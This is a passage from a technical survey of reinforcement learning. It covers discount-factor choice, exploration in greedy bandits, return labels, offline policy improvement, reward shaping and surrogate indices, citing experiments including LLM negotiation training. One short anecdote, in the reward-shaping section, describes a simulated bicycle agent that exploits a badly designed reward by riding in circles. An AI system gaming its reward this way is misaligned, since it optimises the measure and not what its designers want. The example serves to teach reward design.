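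To show this, they hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal if no two actions tie, because the next state doesn't matter. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. To prove this, they give every action some extra probability of leaving the state unchanged. This slows the problem just enough that a planner with the higher γ ranks all policies in the same order as the planner with the lower γ did in the original problem. Close to γ = 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counted the optimal policies in randomly generated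 problems and found that the set grows gradually, so a designer can use γ to adjust its size.

Now let γ be the discount factor used for planning and γ_true the one by which the owner judges the result. Let R be the largest possible reward, n the number of samples for each pair of state and action, and N the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. With probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_true − γ)/((1−γ_true)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) · √(ln(2|S||A|N/δ)/(2n))

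The first term is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_true. The second is the loss from errors in the estimated model. It grows with γ, through both the factor 1/(1−γ)² and N, and shrinks as n increases. An intermediate γ usually gives the lowest total, and more data moves this best γ closer to γ_true.

The bound indicates the direction of the effect much more reliably than its size. With γ_true = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while the most any policy could lose is 100R. The bound also assumes that the rewards are known, so the myopic planner needs no data to choose its policy. Jiang and colleagues prove a second bound without this assumption. It uses a different measure of complexity, which they show in simulations also rises with γ.

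Their main experiment used 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. Each action could lead to five of the ten states. The program learned both rewards and transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short histories of ten random actions each, and the researchers drew 1,000 datasets of each size for every problem. They then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the true problem. In a typical problem, the loss was high for both very short and very long horizons and lower in between. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, far below the true 0.99. Such problems probably favour short horizons, because an action that can lead at random to half the states rarely helps the program reach a reward many steps later.

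The pattern also appeared when the model was exact but the planner could examine only a sample of possible futures. In RockSample, a standard test in which a simulated rover collects rocks of uncertain quality, an intermediate search depth gave the highest reward, and that depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Better prior knowledge can substitute for data. In *POMRL* (2022), a program that put more weight on accurate prior knowledge of the transitions did best with a longer horizon.

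A team can choose the planning discount factor by cross-validation, computing a policy from part of the data and scoring it on the rest with the true discount factor. Across 10,000 random problems, this came close to the best fixed choice at every data size. A fixed value of 0.3 performed poorly when data was plentiful, and 0.99 performed poorly when it was scarce. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores can be biased when the held-out part is small, sometimes in favour of a myopic policy.

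### Playing Tetris with a lower discount factor

Even a program that knows the rules perfectly can benefit from a shorter horizon if it can only approximate the value function. Petrik and Scherrer (2008) showed this in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* using Tetris, where the player arranges falling pieces to complete and clear lines. A line is worth the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural discount factor is 1. Scored by the undiscounted number of lines cleared per game, the program reached about 4,000 when it planned with a discount factor of 1 and slightly more than 20,000 when it planned with factors between 0.84 and 0.88.

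Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, caused by using a discount factor γ lower than the true one, and an approximation error, caused by solving the resulting problem inexactly. According to standard bounds, lowering γ reduces the approximation error much faster than it increases the discount error. But Petrik and Scherrer also show that these bounds can overstate the true error by a factor of around 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the bounds cannot fully explain why lowering γ improves results.

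Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. Clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, whereas the approximation adds an error at every step. Lowering γ therefore removes more accumulated error than reward. This too explains only part of the result, because at an effective discount factor of 0.99, their formula predicts a benefit only when the approximation is very poor.

### Discounting as regularisation

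Regularisation is the general name for methods that reduce overfitting by accepting some bias, for example by penalising extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering γ does exactly this in temporal difference learning. Training with γ gives the same estimates as training with γ_true, if one multiplies the rewards by γ_true/γ, adjusts the learning rate and adds the penalty

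λV(s)², where λ = (γ_true − γ)/(2γ)

The penalty discourages large value estimates. Going from 0.99 to 0.9, for instance, corresponds to λ = 0.05.

In experiments on small random grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount factor helped most when there was little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the model's parameters worked about as well there. Results on simulated robots varied more between tasks, but less data generally favoured a lower discount factor. In a robot task, Tessler and Mannor found that their learning algorithm failed with discount factors above 0.99, even though the task lasted longer than the horizon of about a hundred steps that 0.99 implies.

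*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains why even coverage helps. It proves that planning with a lower γ gives the same policy as planning with γ_true on a model that blends every action's estimated next-state probabilities with one common distribution. The weight on the common distribution is (γ_true − γ)/γ_true. The policies match because the common distribution adds the same amount to every action's score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. At γ = 0 only the common distribution remains, so no action affects the next state and the problem becomes a contextual bandit.

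One can think of this blending as adding imaginary observations to the data, in the same proportion for every action. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary observation for every ten real ones, so an action with 1,000 observations gets 100 and an action with 10 gets one. Sensible regularisation would instead correct the least-tested estimates most. Rathnam and colleagues found that, across their test problems, adding a fixed number of imaginary observations for each state and action worked better than lowering the discount factor.

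Recent work has looked for more selective ways to shorten the horizon. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets the discount factor vary with the state. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studies AI agents that work through a computer's command line and learn from recordings of long tasks. Its bound has the same tradeoff as the 2015 bound, since training on more of each recording removes bias but makes estimation harder. In its experiments, performance rose with recording length, but the gains diminished beyond an intermediate length.

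A short horizon can also discard information that more data won't restore. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct a problem in which a greedy action earns 1 at each step, but taking it even once leads to a large penalty at the end. Over ten steps with a penalty of 100, the greedy policy totals −90, while a policy that never takes the greedy action totals 0. A learner that sees only the ten rewards before the penalty chooses the greedy policy even with unlimited data. So a team that shortens the horizon because its data is scarce should reconsider as it collects more.

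### An unlucky first draw

When a program collects its own data, its choices determine what it learns next, and always taking the action that looks best can stop it from learning altogether.

Suppose a website can show one of two banners. Visitors click on banner A with probability 0.8 and on banner B with probability 0.5. A program shows each banner once, and from then on shows the one with the higher click rate so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the first visitor ignores A and the second clicks on B. The click rates are then 0 for A and 1 for B. B's rate will fall towards 0.5 but never reach 0, because B already has one click, so the program never shows A again.

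This mistake loses about 3,000 clicks over 10,000 visitors. The forecast for B becomes extremely accurate as the log grows, but A's average stays at 0, based on a single visitor. If the program instead chose a banner at random for 2% of visitors, it would show A to about one visitor in a hundred, and A's average would soon overtake B's.

Regret is the shortfall compared with always choosing the best action. Here the expected regret is at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 clicks per visitor, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors. When a program learns successfully, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of visitors, so its average loss per decision approaches zero.

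### Future states and future information

The banner program does not account for the value of learning more about A. Ignoring future states does not reduce its reward, because its choice of banner does not affect the next visitor.

The one-step tutor, by contrast, would still give answers even after testing hints on a random selection of novices, because it does not account for future states.

Planning further ahead doesn't make a program gather the information it lacks. Suppose the tutor that plans with γ = 0.9 has tried five hints. If a hint really works half the time, there is a 3% chance that all five fail. If they do all fail, the program estimates that hints never work and stops giving them, so it never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Raising γ to 0.99 changes nothing, because the program still plans with the same wrong estimate.

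In principle, one can combine the two by including the program's beliefs in the state. Rathnam and colleagues describe this approach, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. An informative action then leads to a better state because the program knows more there, and a far-sighted planner will count that benefit. But there are usually far too many possible beliefs for an exact solution, so most teams handle exploration separately. Exploration matters for far-sighted learners too. In a mailing experiment covered later, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised learning when the logs contained too little variation.

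### When greedy choice learns anyway

Deliberate exploration can be hard to justify when each decision affects a person. In a drug trial, for example, it means giving some patients a treatment that the doctors currently believe is worse. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) therefore examines when a greedy program, which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, would learn without deliberate exploration.

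When people vary enough, deliberate exploration can be unnecessary. If age determines which of two drugs works better, a clinic with patients of all ages will keep prescribing both drugs and learning about both. Bastani and colleagues (final version published in 2021) proved that greedy choice between two actions can succeed when contexts vary enough, and Kannan and colleagues built on this work. The conditions in Bastani and colleagues' proof are demanding and imply, for instance, that the best policy uses each action for a substantial share of cases.

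Kannan and colleagues' guarantee requires much less variety. An adversary chooses the contexts, and a little random noise then perturbs every feature. Expected rewards are linear in the features. If one formula covers all the options, as when choosing which volunteer should join a trial, the greedy program's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. If each action has its own formula, the program also needs a small starting sample for every action. Without one, in some simple cases, it has a constant chance of getting stuck, as the banner program did. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the program adds the noise to the contexts itself.

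In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) found an exact condition for success that covers many more problems. They assume the program is given some structure linking the rewards of different actions. For example, suppose the website is told that the two click rates add up to 1.3. If it gets stuck on B, it will eventually learn that B's rate is 0.5. It can then calculate that A's rate is 0.8 and switch to A.

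Without that knowledge, the program has no reason to switch, since B's rate could be 0.5 and A's only 0.3. Slivkins and colleagues call such an alternative a decoy. It matches the truth about one inferior action but makes that action look like the best. They prove that if no decoy is compatible with the known structure, the greedy program's regret grows only logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If a decoy does exist and the program starts with one sample of each action, it has some chance, possibly very small, of choosing the inferior action forever.

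The proof for this exact condition requires a finite set of possible reward functions, though part of it extends to infinite sets. Any algorithm that stops using an action once it is confident the action is inferior also succeeds wherever greedy choice does, so greedy choice succeeds because the problem is easy. In common types of problem without contexts, including those with linear rewards, greedy choice fails in almost every case. With varied contexts, it succeeds when rewards are linear in the features, but it still fails in almost every case when the program can assume only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards.

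## Can a one-step model be trained on long-run returns instead?

A team can use the same logs and regression method to make far-sighted decisions if it trains the model to predict the return that followed each action, instead of only the next reward.

### Return labels

The simplest way to compute these labels is to work backwards through each history. The last row's label is its own reward, and each earlier row's label is its reward plus γ times the label of the next row. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a tutor gives two hints in a short lesson, after which the student solves two exercises, for rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The labels, from last to first, are 2, 3.8, 3.42 and 3.08. The first hint earned no immediate reward, but its label includes the discounted rewards from the exercises the student solved later.

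The team can then shuffle the rows as before, because each label already contains the later rewards. With enough data, the regression approaches the average return that followed action a in state s. If a single policy made all the decisions, this average is the action value Q(s,a) under that policy. (The state has to include whatever the old policy used to choose its actions. If a human tutor gave hints mainly to students who looked alert, and the log doesn't record alertness, the regression will credit the hints with the effects of alertness.)

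Return labels are noisier than reward labels, and they take time to arrive. Nobody knows the two-year return of a customer who joined last month. A team that can't wait has to fill in the missing returns with an estimated value or a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome.

### Why the greedy choice is an improvement

Choosing the action with the highest predicted return is one round of policy improvement. A classical theorem guarantees that this doesn't lower the expected return if the predictions are right. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) state a general form of it in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, where Q_old is the action value under the old policy. If the new policy's actions have at least as high an average Q_old as the old policy's actions in every state, then the new policy's expected return is at least as high from every starting state.

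The one-line proof uses the performance difference lemma, under which V_new − V_old is a discounted sum of the old policy's advantages. By assumption, the new policy's average advantage in each state is zero or more, so the sum is also zero or more. The greedy policy always meets this condition because the highest action value in a state is never below the average.

The theorem applies when the new policy chooses every action, even though Q_old measures the return from changing one action and then following the old policy. The later changes cannot lower the return, so the greedy policy's true return is at least as high as the regression predicted.

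If each predicted return can be wrong by up to ε, the greedy choice can be worse than the old policy's average action by up to 2ε per decision, and the new policy can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) in total. More data reduces this loss towards zero. A myopic policy, by contrast, can be worse than the old policy even with perfect predictions, as when a one-step tutor replaces one that gave hints. The theorem compares the new policy only with the old one, so a policy trained on long-run returns may still be far from optimal.

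### The same tutor with different logs

How much one round achieves depends on which policy produced the log. In the earlier example, a student needs two hints to become skilled, and the rewards are 0 for a hint, 1 for an answer, and 2 at every step once the student is skilled. The only change here is that an answer sends a halfway student, who has had one hint, back to novice. Starting from a novice with γ = 0.9, giving two hints is worth 16.2 and always answering is worth 10.

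The table shows the average return label for each decision, under three policies that might have produced the log.

| Decision | Always answer | Hint only to halfway students | Choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a novice | 10 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Hint to a novice | 9 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Answer a halfway student | 10 | 10 | 13.4 |
| Hint to a halfway student | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Suppose first that the old tutor always gave answers, except for enough trial hints to estimate the values in the first column. The first round switches only halfway students to hints, as in the earlier version of the example. Once the team deploys this policy and collects new returns, the second column applies, and the second round switches novices to hints too.

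The team needs new data before running the same regression again. The returns in the first log show what happens when the old tutor makes the later decisions, but after one round a new tutor has replaced it.

If the log comes from a tutor who chose at random, one round is enough. A random tutor gives the second hint half the time, which is often enough to make hinting to a novice slightly better than the alternative (14.1 against 13.4). The random tutor's average return starting with a novice is only 13.7, well below the optimum of 16.2, but the values learned from its log rank every action correctly.

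This doesn't always work. If the student needs four hints in a row, the best policy is still to hint, which has a value of 13.1. But after a first hint, a random tutor gives the next three only one time in eight. Under the random tutor's values, a hint to a novice scores 7.6 and an answer 8.1, so the greedy tutor never starts hinting. The program can solve this by looking further ahead. If it compares sequences of three actions, each followed by random ones, the best sequence that starts with a hint scores 9.5, and the best that starts with an answer scores 8.4.

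### How often random play points to the best action

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how common the favourable case is. They took 155 problems from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. Some were shortened to between 10 and 200 steps. None had any randomness after the start. They listed every reachable state, up to tens of millions per problem, so they could calculate the exact action values of a policy that chooses uniformly at random.

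Acting greedily on these random-play values, with no further rounds of improvement, was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems. The researchers also ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that improves its policy over many rounds, for five million steps on each problem. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems, made up of 80 of the 104 where acting greedily was optimal (77%) and 15 of the other 51 (29%).

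To cover the remaining problems, Laidlaw and colleagues define a measure that they call the effective horizon. (It is different from the 1/(1−γ) that also goes by that name.) It comes from a simple procedure:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the end, and repeat this m times.
3. Average the returns for each sequence, and take the first action of the best one.
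4. Move on to the next step and start again.

If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon H is k + log_A(m), using the k and m that find an optimal policy with the least experience. Finding that policy takes T²A^H steps of experience, where T is the length of the game. In the worst case, an algorithm has to try nearly all A^T possible action sequences. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway (T = 50), H is at most 10.2.

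Delaying rewards doesn't by itself make the effective horizon long. Suppose each correct action in a game earns a reward of 1. A program can easily find the best policy whether the rewards arrive immediately or as a total at the end, because random play after a correct action still leads to a higher total on average. If the total arrives at the end, a model of the next reward would have only zeros to predict until the last step. The effective horizon is about as long as the game when only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, because random play almost never finds that sequence.

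Across the benchmark problems that PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed. The correlation between PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, was slightly lower, at 0.77.

Adding randomness gives similar results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the same games so that each chosen action had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of them, always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random play afterwards, achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. The researchers also built a learner that estimates these expected returns by regression on observed returns, with a few steps of lookahead where needed. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved,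 and none of those that both failed to solve.

These are games and puzzles, where random moves do no harm. A clinic can't treat patients at random for a year to collect better data. Designers also tend to give games frequent feedback that a beginner can find by chance, so the two-thirds share may not hold for other problems.

### Problems with only right or wrong endings

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the random policy's values are always good enough for problems with three properties: actions have no random effects, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state (so the states form a tree), and the only reward comes at the end, for a right answer. A large language model (LLM) writing out the solution to a maths problem fits this description, since each action adds a token (a word or part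 of one) and a checker marks the final answer.

An action's value under random play is proportional to the chance that a random continuation ends in a right answer. This chance is above zero exactly when a right answer is still reachable. The greedy policy therefore chooses an action that keeps a right answer reachable whenever there is one, so it ends at a right answer if one is reachable from the start.

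The argument fails if some right answers are worth more than others. Suppose one action leads to ten possible endings, one worth 10 and the rest worth nothing, and another leads to ten endings worth 2 each. Random play averages 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, so the greedy policy takes the second and earns 2, when it could have earned 10 by taking the first.

Choosing the action with the best return under random play can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action succeeds half the time whatever follows, and another always succeeds if followed by the one right choice out of ten. Random play succeeds 50% of the time after the first action and 10% after the second, so the greedy policy picks the first, even though the second could lead to success every time. Conversations with people involve this kind of chance, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their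 conditions may not hold when a model uses tools or gets feedback along the way.

The paper's training method, ROVER, is only loosely based on the theorem. Random tokens would almost never form a correct solution, so ROVER learns from solutions that the language model writes itself, and collects new ones as the model changes. It gives every token in a solution the final reward, minus the average reward for that problem, plus an estimate of the average value over all possible next tokens. It then samples among promising tokens instead of always taking the best one, which keeps the solutions varied.

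On seven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ROVER solved an average of 48.4% of problems at the first attempt, against 41.1% for the strongest of four standard methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 36.5% and 35.3%. The larger model's advantage grew with repeated attempts. On three sets of competition problems, the share it solved at least once in 256 tries was 16.8 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The experiments show the practical method works but are weak evidence for the theorem, because the policy ROVER learns from is far from random.

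### One round or many on a fixed log

Most logs come from a policy that was neither random nor optimal, and often nobody can collect more data. Learning from such a fixed log is called offline reinforcement learning. In principle, a program can improve its policy many times using the same log, by estimating the value of each new policy from the old policy's data. This kind of estimation is called off-policy evaluation, and it is much harder than averaging observed returns.

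Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested whether the extra rounds are worth it. Their one-step method estimates the action values of the policy that produced the log, then improves on that policy once. It estimates these values by temporal difference learning instead of from full returns, but the target is the same Q. The improvement step has to keep to actions like those in the log. In one version, the program draws several actions from an imitation of the old policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

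The scores below are from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, on which an expert controller scores about 100. They compare one round of improvement, a few rounds, and continuous improvement, all with the same rule for staying close to the data.

| Robot and source of data | One round | A few rounds | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre controller | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
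| Walker, mediocre controller | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Cheetah, mediocre controller | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, random actions | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| Cheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why extra rounds can make the policy worse. First, as the policy moves away from the one that produced the log, fewer of the recorded actions resemble what it would do, so the log provides less evidence about the policy's value. Second, the greedy choice favours actions whose values the program has overestimated, and the next round builds on these overestimates without correcting them.

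With random data, the extra rounds helped on these two robots. The log covers many different actions, which makes off-policy evaluation more reliable, and a policy that has to stay close to random behaviour can't improve much in one step. This is consistent with the results on games, because Laidlaw and colleagues calculated exact values and didn't limit how far the greedy policy could move from random play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend trying one round first, especially when the old policy was already fairly good, and expect further rounds to help when the log is large and varied. But they used the simulator to choose among six settings for each method, which a team with only a log can't do.

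*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) takes the same approach to problems with a fixed list of actions. The method learns the old policy's values and acts greedily on them only at deployment. The paper gives conditions under which this single step is optimal, but there is no guarantee in general.

A team can also divide a single improvement into smaller steps. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained a chain of up to four policies in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, requiring each policy to stay close to the previous one instead of to the data. When they allowed a moderately large total change, the last of four policies averaged 79.9 on nine D4RL tasks, while a single policy averaged 41.9. When they allowed only small changes, the two scored nearly the same. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping each policy close to the previous one, because the average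 score was about the same when the later policies all had to stay close to the first.

### Several rounds with fresh data

A company that runs a chatbot can collect new conversations after every update, which avoids most of the problems with old logs. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues designed their method, IterPO, for this setting. The state is the whole conversation so far, an action is one complete reply, and the reward comes when the conversation ends. Each round has four steps:

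1. Deploy the current model and record complete conversations.
2. Label every reply with the discounted return that followed it.
3. Fit a regression that predicts this return from the conversation and the reply.
4. Train the model to write replies with high predicted returns.

There are too many possible replies to compare them all, so the last step uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training on single replies. The model writes eight replies to the same message, the regression scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require simulating the rest of the conversation, because the score already includes an estimate of what will follow.

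Jiang, Samanta and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter language model on each side, and trained only one side. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. They set γ to 0.9 per turn, so an early deal was worth more than the same deal later. They also trained a version with γ = 0, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the average discounted return on new scenarios over three training runs.

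| Task | Before training | γ = 0 | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (sell an item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (split a sum of money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (divide books, hats and balls) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (divide camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview (agree on five terms) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (agree on five project issues) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

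According to the paper's appendix, the γ = 0 version was trained on the reward of the current turn alone, which is zero except at the turn that closes a deal. The model therefore learned to write replies that close a good deal immediately. A question about the other side's priorities was labelled 0, however much it helped later. In ordinary chatbot training, a reward model instead scores every reply for how much people would like it, so the table doesn't show how well that kind of training would do.

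It does explain some of the results. In Craigslist, closing quickly at a good price is nearly the whole task. After training with IterPO, the seller needed an average of only one round of bargaining, so there were very few later rewards for the γ = 0 version to leave out. In Deal or No Deal, a good offer depends on what the other side wants. In one scenario, the untrained model talked for eleven turns without reaching a deal. After four rounds of IterPO, it used the partner's stated preferences to propose a split that gave each side 8 of 10 possible points, and the partner accepted at once. The model traded items it valued less for ones it valued more in 80% of Deal or No Deal conversations, up from 72%.

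IterPO's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. With three runs, the differences in Ultimatum and Job Interview are within the noise. The table's scores also come from the round that did best during training. After the final round, IterPO was behind the γ = 0 version on new Alliance scenarios (0.51 to 0.55), although its lead in Deal or No Deal was even larger than in the table. In a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model, IterPO was far ahead in Alliance (0.83 to 0.43) but slightly behind in Deal or No Deal (0.38 to 0.39). The long-run label seems to help on average, but it's hard to predict which tasks it will help on.

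On CaSiNo, both versions did worse than a much cruder method that encouraged every reply in conversations that ended in agreement and discouraged all other replies. That method scored 0.54. It also uses a long-run label, because it judges each reply by how the whole conversation turned out.

IterPO needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because returns that are all zero contain no information. The model's replies also need to vary, because the regression can't reliably estimate the value of replies the model almost never writes. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues suggest having the model vary its tone or length at random, but the returns would then describe the varied policy instead of the original one, so off-policy evaluation would be needed again. The partner in these experiments was another language model, so we don't yet know how well the method works with real customers.

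### Putting the future into the reward

Another option is to change the reward itself so that the immediate payoff contains the long-run information, but this can easily go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the program rode in circles around the starting point.

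Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

new reward = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a full circle gains no added reward overall, because the potential ends where it started. In general, the additions along any path cancel from one step to the next, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, and only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that the final state has a potential of 0 when γ = 1. Every action value in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the optimal policy is the same for any choice of Φ.

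A program that plans for the long run can therefore use any potential, and a good one just helps it learn faster. A myopic program is different, because the potential changes which action has the highest immediate reward. Suppose Φ is the optimal value function V*. The expected new reward is then

r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

This new reward is the action's advantage under the optimal policy. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others, so a model that predicts only the next reward now makes the optimal choice. In the two-hint example, V* is 16.2 for a novice, 18 for a halfway student and 20 for a skilled one. For a novice, the new reward is 1 + 0.9 × 16.2 − 16.2 = −0.62 for answering and 0.9 × 18 − 16.2 = 0 for hinting. For a halfway student, it is −2.42 for answering and 0 for hinting, so the one-step tutor gives both hints.

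In practice Φ is an estimate of V*, because a designer who knew V* would not need to learn anything. For a grid world in which 80% of moves succeed, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as Φ. A person who rates each action by where it is likely to lead provides a similar estimate, based on judgement.

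The estimate Φ can also come from the old policy's values. The expected new reward is then the advantage under the old policy, and choosing the action with the highest expected new reward is the same single round of improvement as before. For example, with the values of the tutor who always answers, a hint to a novice has a new reward of −1 and an answer has 0, so novices still get answers. This label is less noisy than a full return because it contains the randomness of only one step, but it inherits any errors in Φ.

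## Can an early measurement stand in for a distant outcome?

A newspaper that cares about three-year revenue can't wait three years to measure it before deciding who should get a discount this month, so it needs a surrogate, an earlier measurement that stands in for the later one. Cancer researchers use tumour shrinkage as a surrogate when they judge a drug, because survival takes years to observe.

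### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion: among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment and those who did not must have the same distribution of outcomes. If two patients have tumours of the same size after a trial, for instance, their survival chances must be equal even though only one of them took the drug. Let A be the action, S the surrogate, Y the outcome and X whatever the researchers knew about the person beforehand. Then

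P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X)

A single measurement seldom meets this criterion, because most actions work in several ways at once. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several early measurements into one number, the late outcome that they predict:

index(s,x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The procedure needs two datasets:

1. Take old records that contain both the early measurements and the eventual outcome. They need not show who received which action.
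2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the early measurements and X.
3. Run a new experiment and wait only for the early measurements.
4. Compute the index for each person and treat it as the outcome. To train a decision rule, use it as the reward.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In old school records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each point in reading with 0.3. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The weights 0.5 and 0.3 come from data, unlike the penalties for later harm in some health apps, which are set by hand.

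Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) point out in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that a surrogate index closely resembles a value function. The early measurements describe the state that an action leads to, and the index estimates that state's value. Prentice's criterion then resembles the Markov property, since it requires the action to affect the future only through that state.

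### Three assumptions

The index gives the correct average effect if three conditions hold. The experiment must assign actions at random, or at least based only on recorded information. The action must affect the outcome only through the early measurements (surrogacy). And people with the same early measurements must have the same average outcome in the old records and the new experiment (comparability).

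Surrogacy fails when an action affects the outcome by a route that nobody measured. Smaller classes might improve children's self-control, which could raise their later earnings without changing their test scores. Comparability can fail when the old records come from a different place. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of a job-training experiment in Guatemala in which researchers use Mexican social security data to link early employment to later employment.

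### More clicks, fewer renewals

Surrogates can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a news site tests clickbait headlines to learn how they affect renewals a year later. Its records from when it used ordinary headlines show how often three kinds of reader renewed.

| Behaviour in the first week | Renewal rate | Share of readers, ordinary headlines | Share of readers, clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
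| Opens many stories and finishes them | 90% | 40% | 28% |
| Opens many stories but abandons them | 40% | 10% | 42% |
| Opens few stories | 40% | 50% | 30% |

Suppose the site records only how many stories each reader opens. In the old records, readers who opened many stories renewed 80% of the time, because most of them also finished what they opened. Other readers renewed 40% of the time. Clickbait raises the share of readers who open many stories from 50% to 70%, so the predicted renewal rate rises from 60% to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

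The true rate falls to 0.28 × 90% + 0.72 × 40% = 54%. Clickbait has raised the surrogate and lowered the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. If the site also records whether readers finish the stories, the index uses all three rows of the table and correctly predicts 54%. (Athey and colleagues use a similar example, in which clicks on an advert mislead but time spent on the seller's website helps to correct the error.)

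More measurements don't always solve the problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the index can fail if a hidden factor influences both the early measurements and the outcome, even when the whole effect passes through those measurements. For example, people with more free time may open more stories and also renew more often. If free time accounted for the whole gap between 80% and 40%, getting busy people to open more stories would not change renewals, but the index based on clicks would still predict a gain of 8 percentage points. If the extra clicks also annoyed readers slightly, renewals would fall while the index predicted a rise. Both this paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) propose versions of the index that allow for hidden factors.

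### Job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested their method on an experiment whose long-term result was already known. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside, California, randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job program called GAIN (4,405 people) or to a control group (1,040). Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

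To see how early they could have known this, Athey and colleagues hid the later Riverside data. They used records of 13,725 people in three other Californian locations to build an index that predicts average employment over the nine years from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. They then applied the index to Riverside and compared its estimate with a naive one, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

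| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

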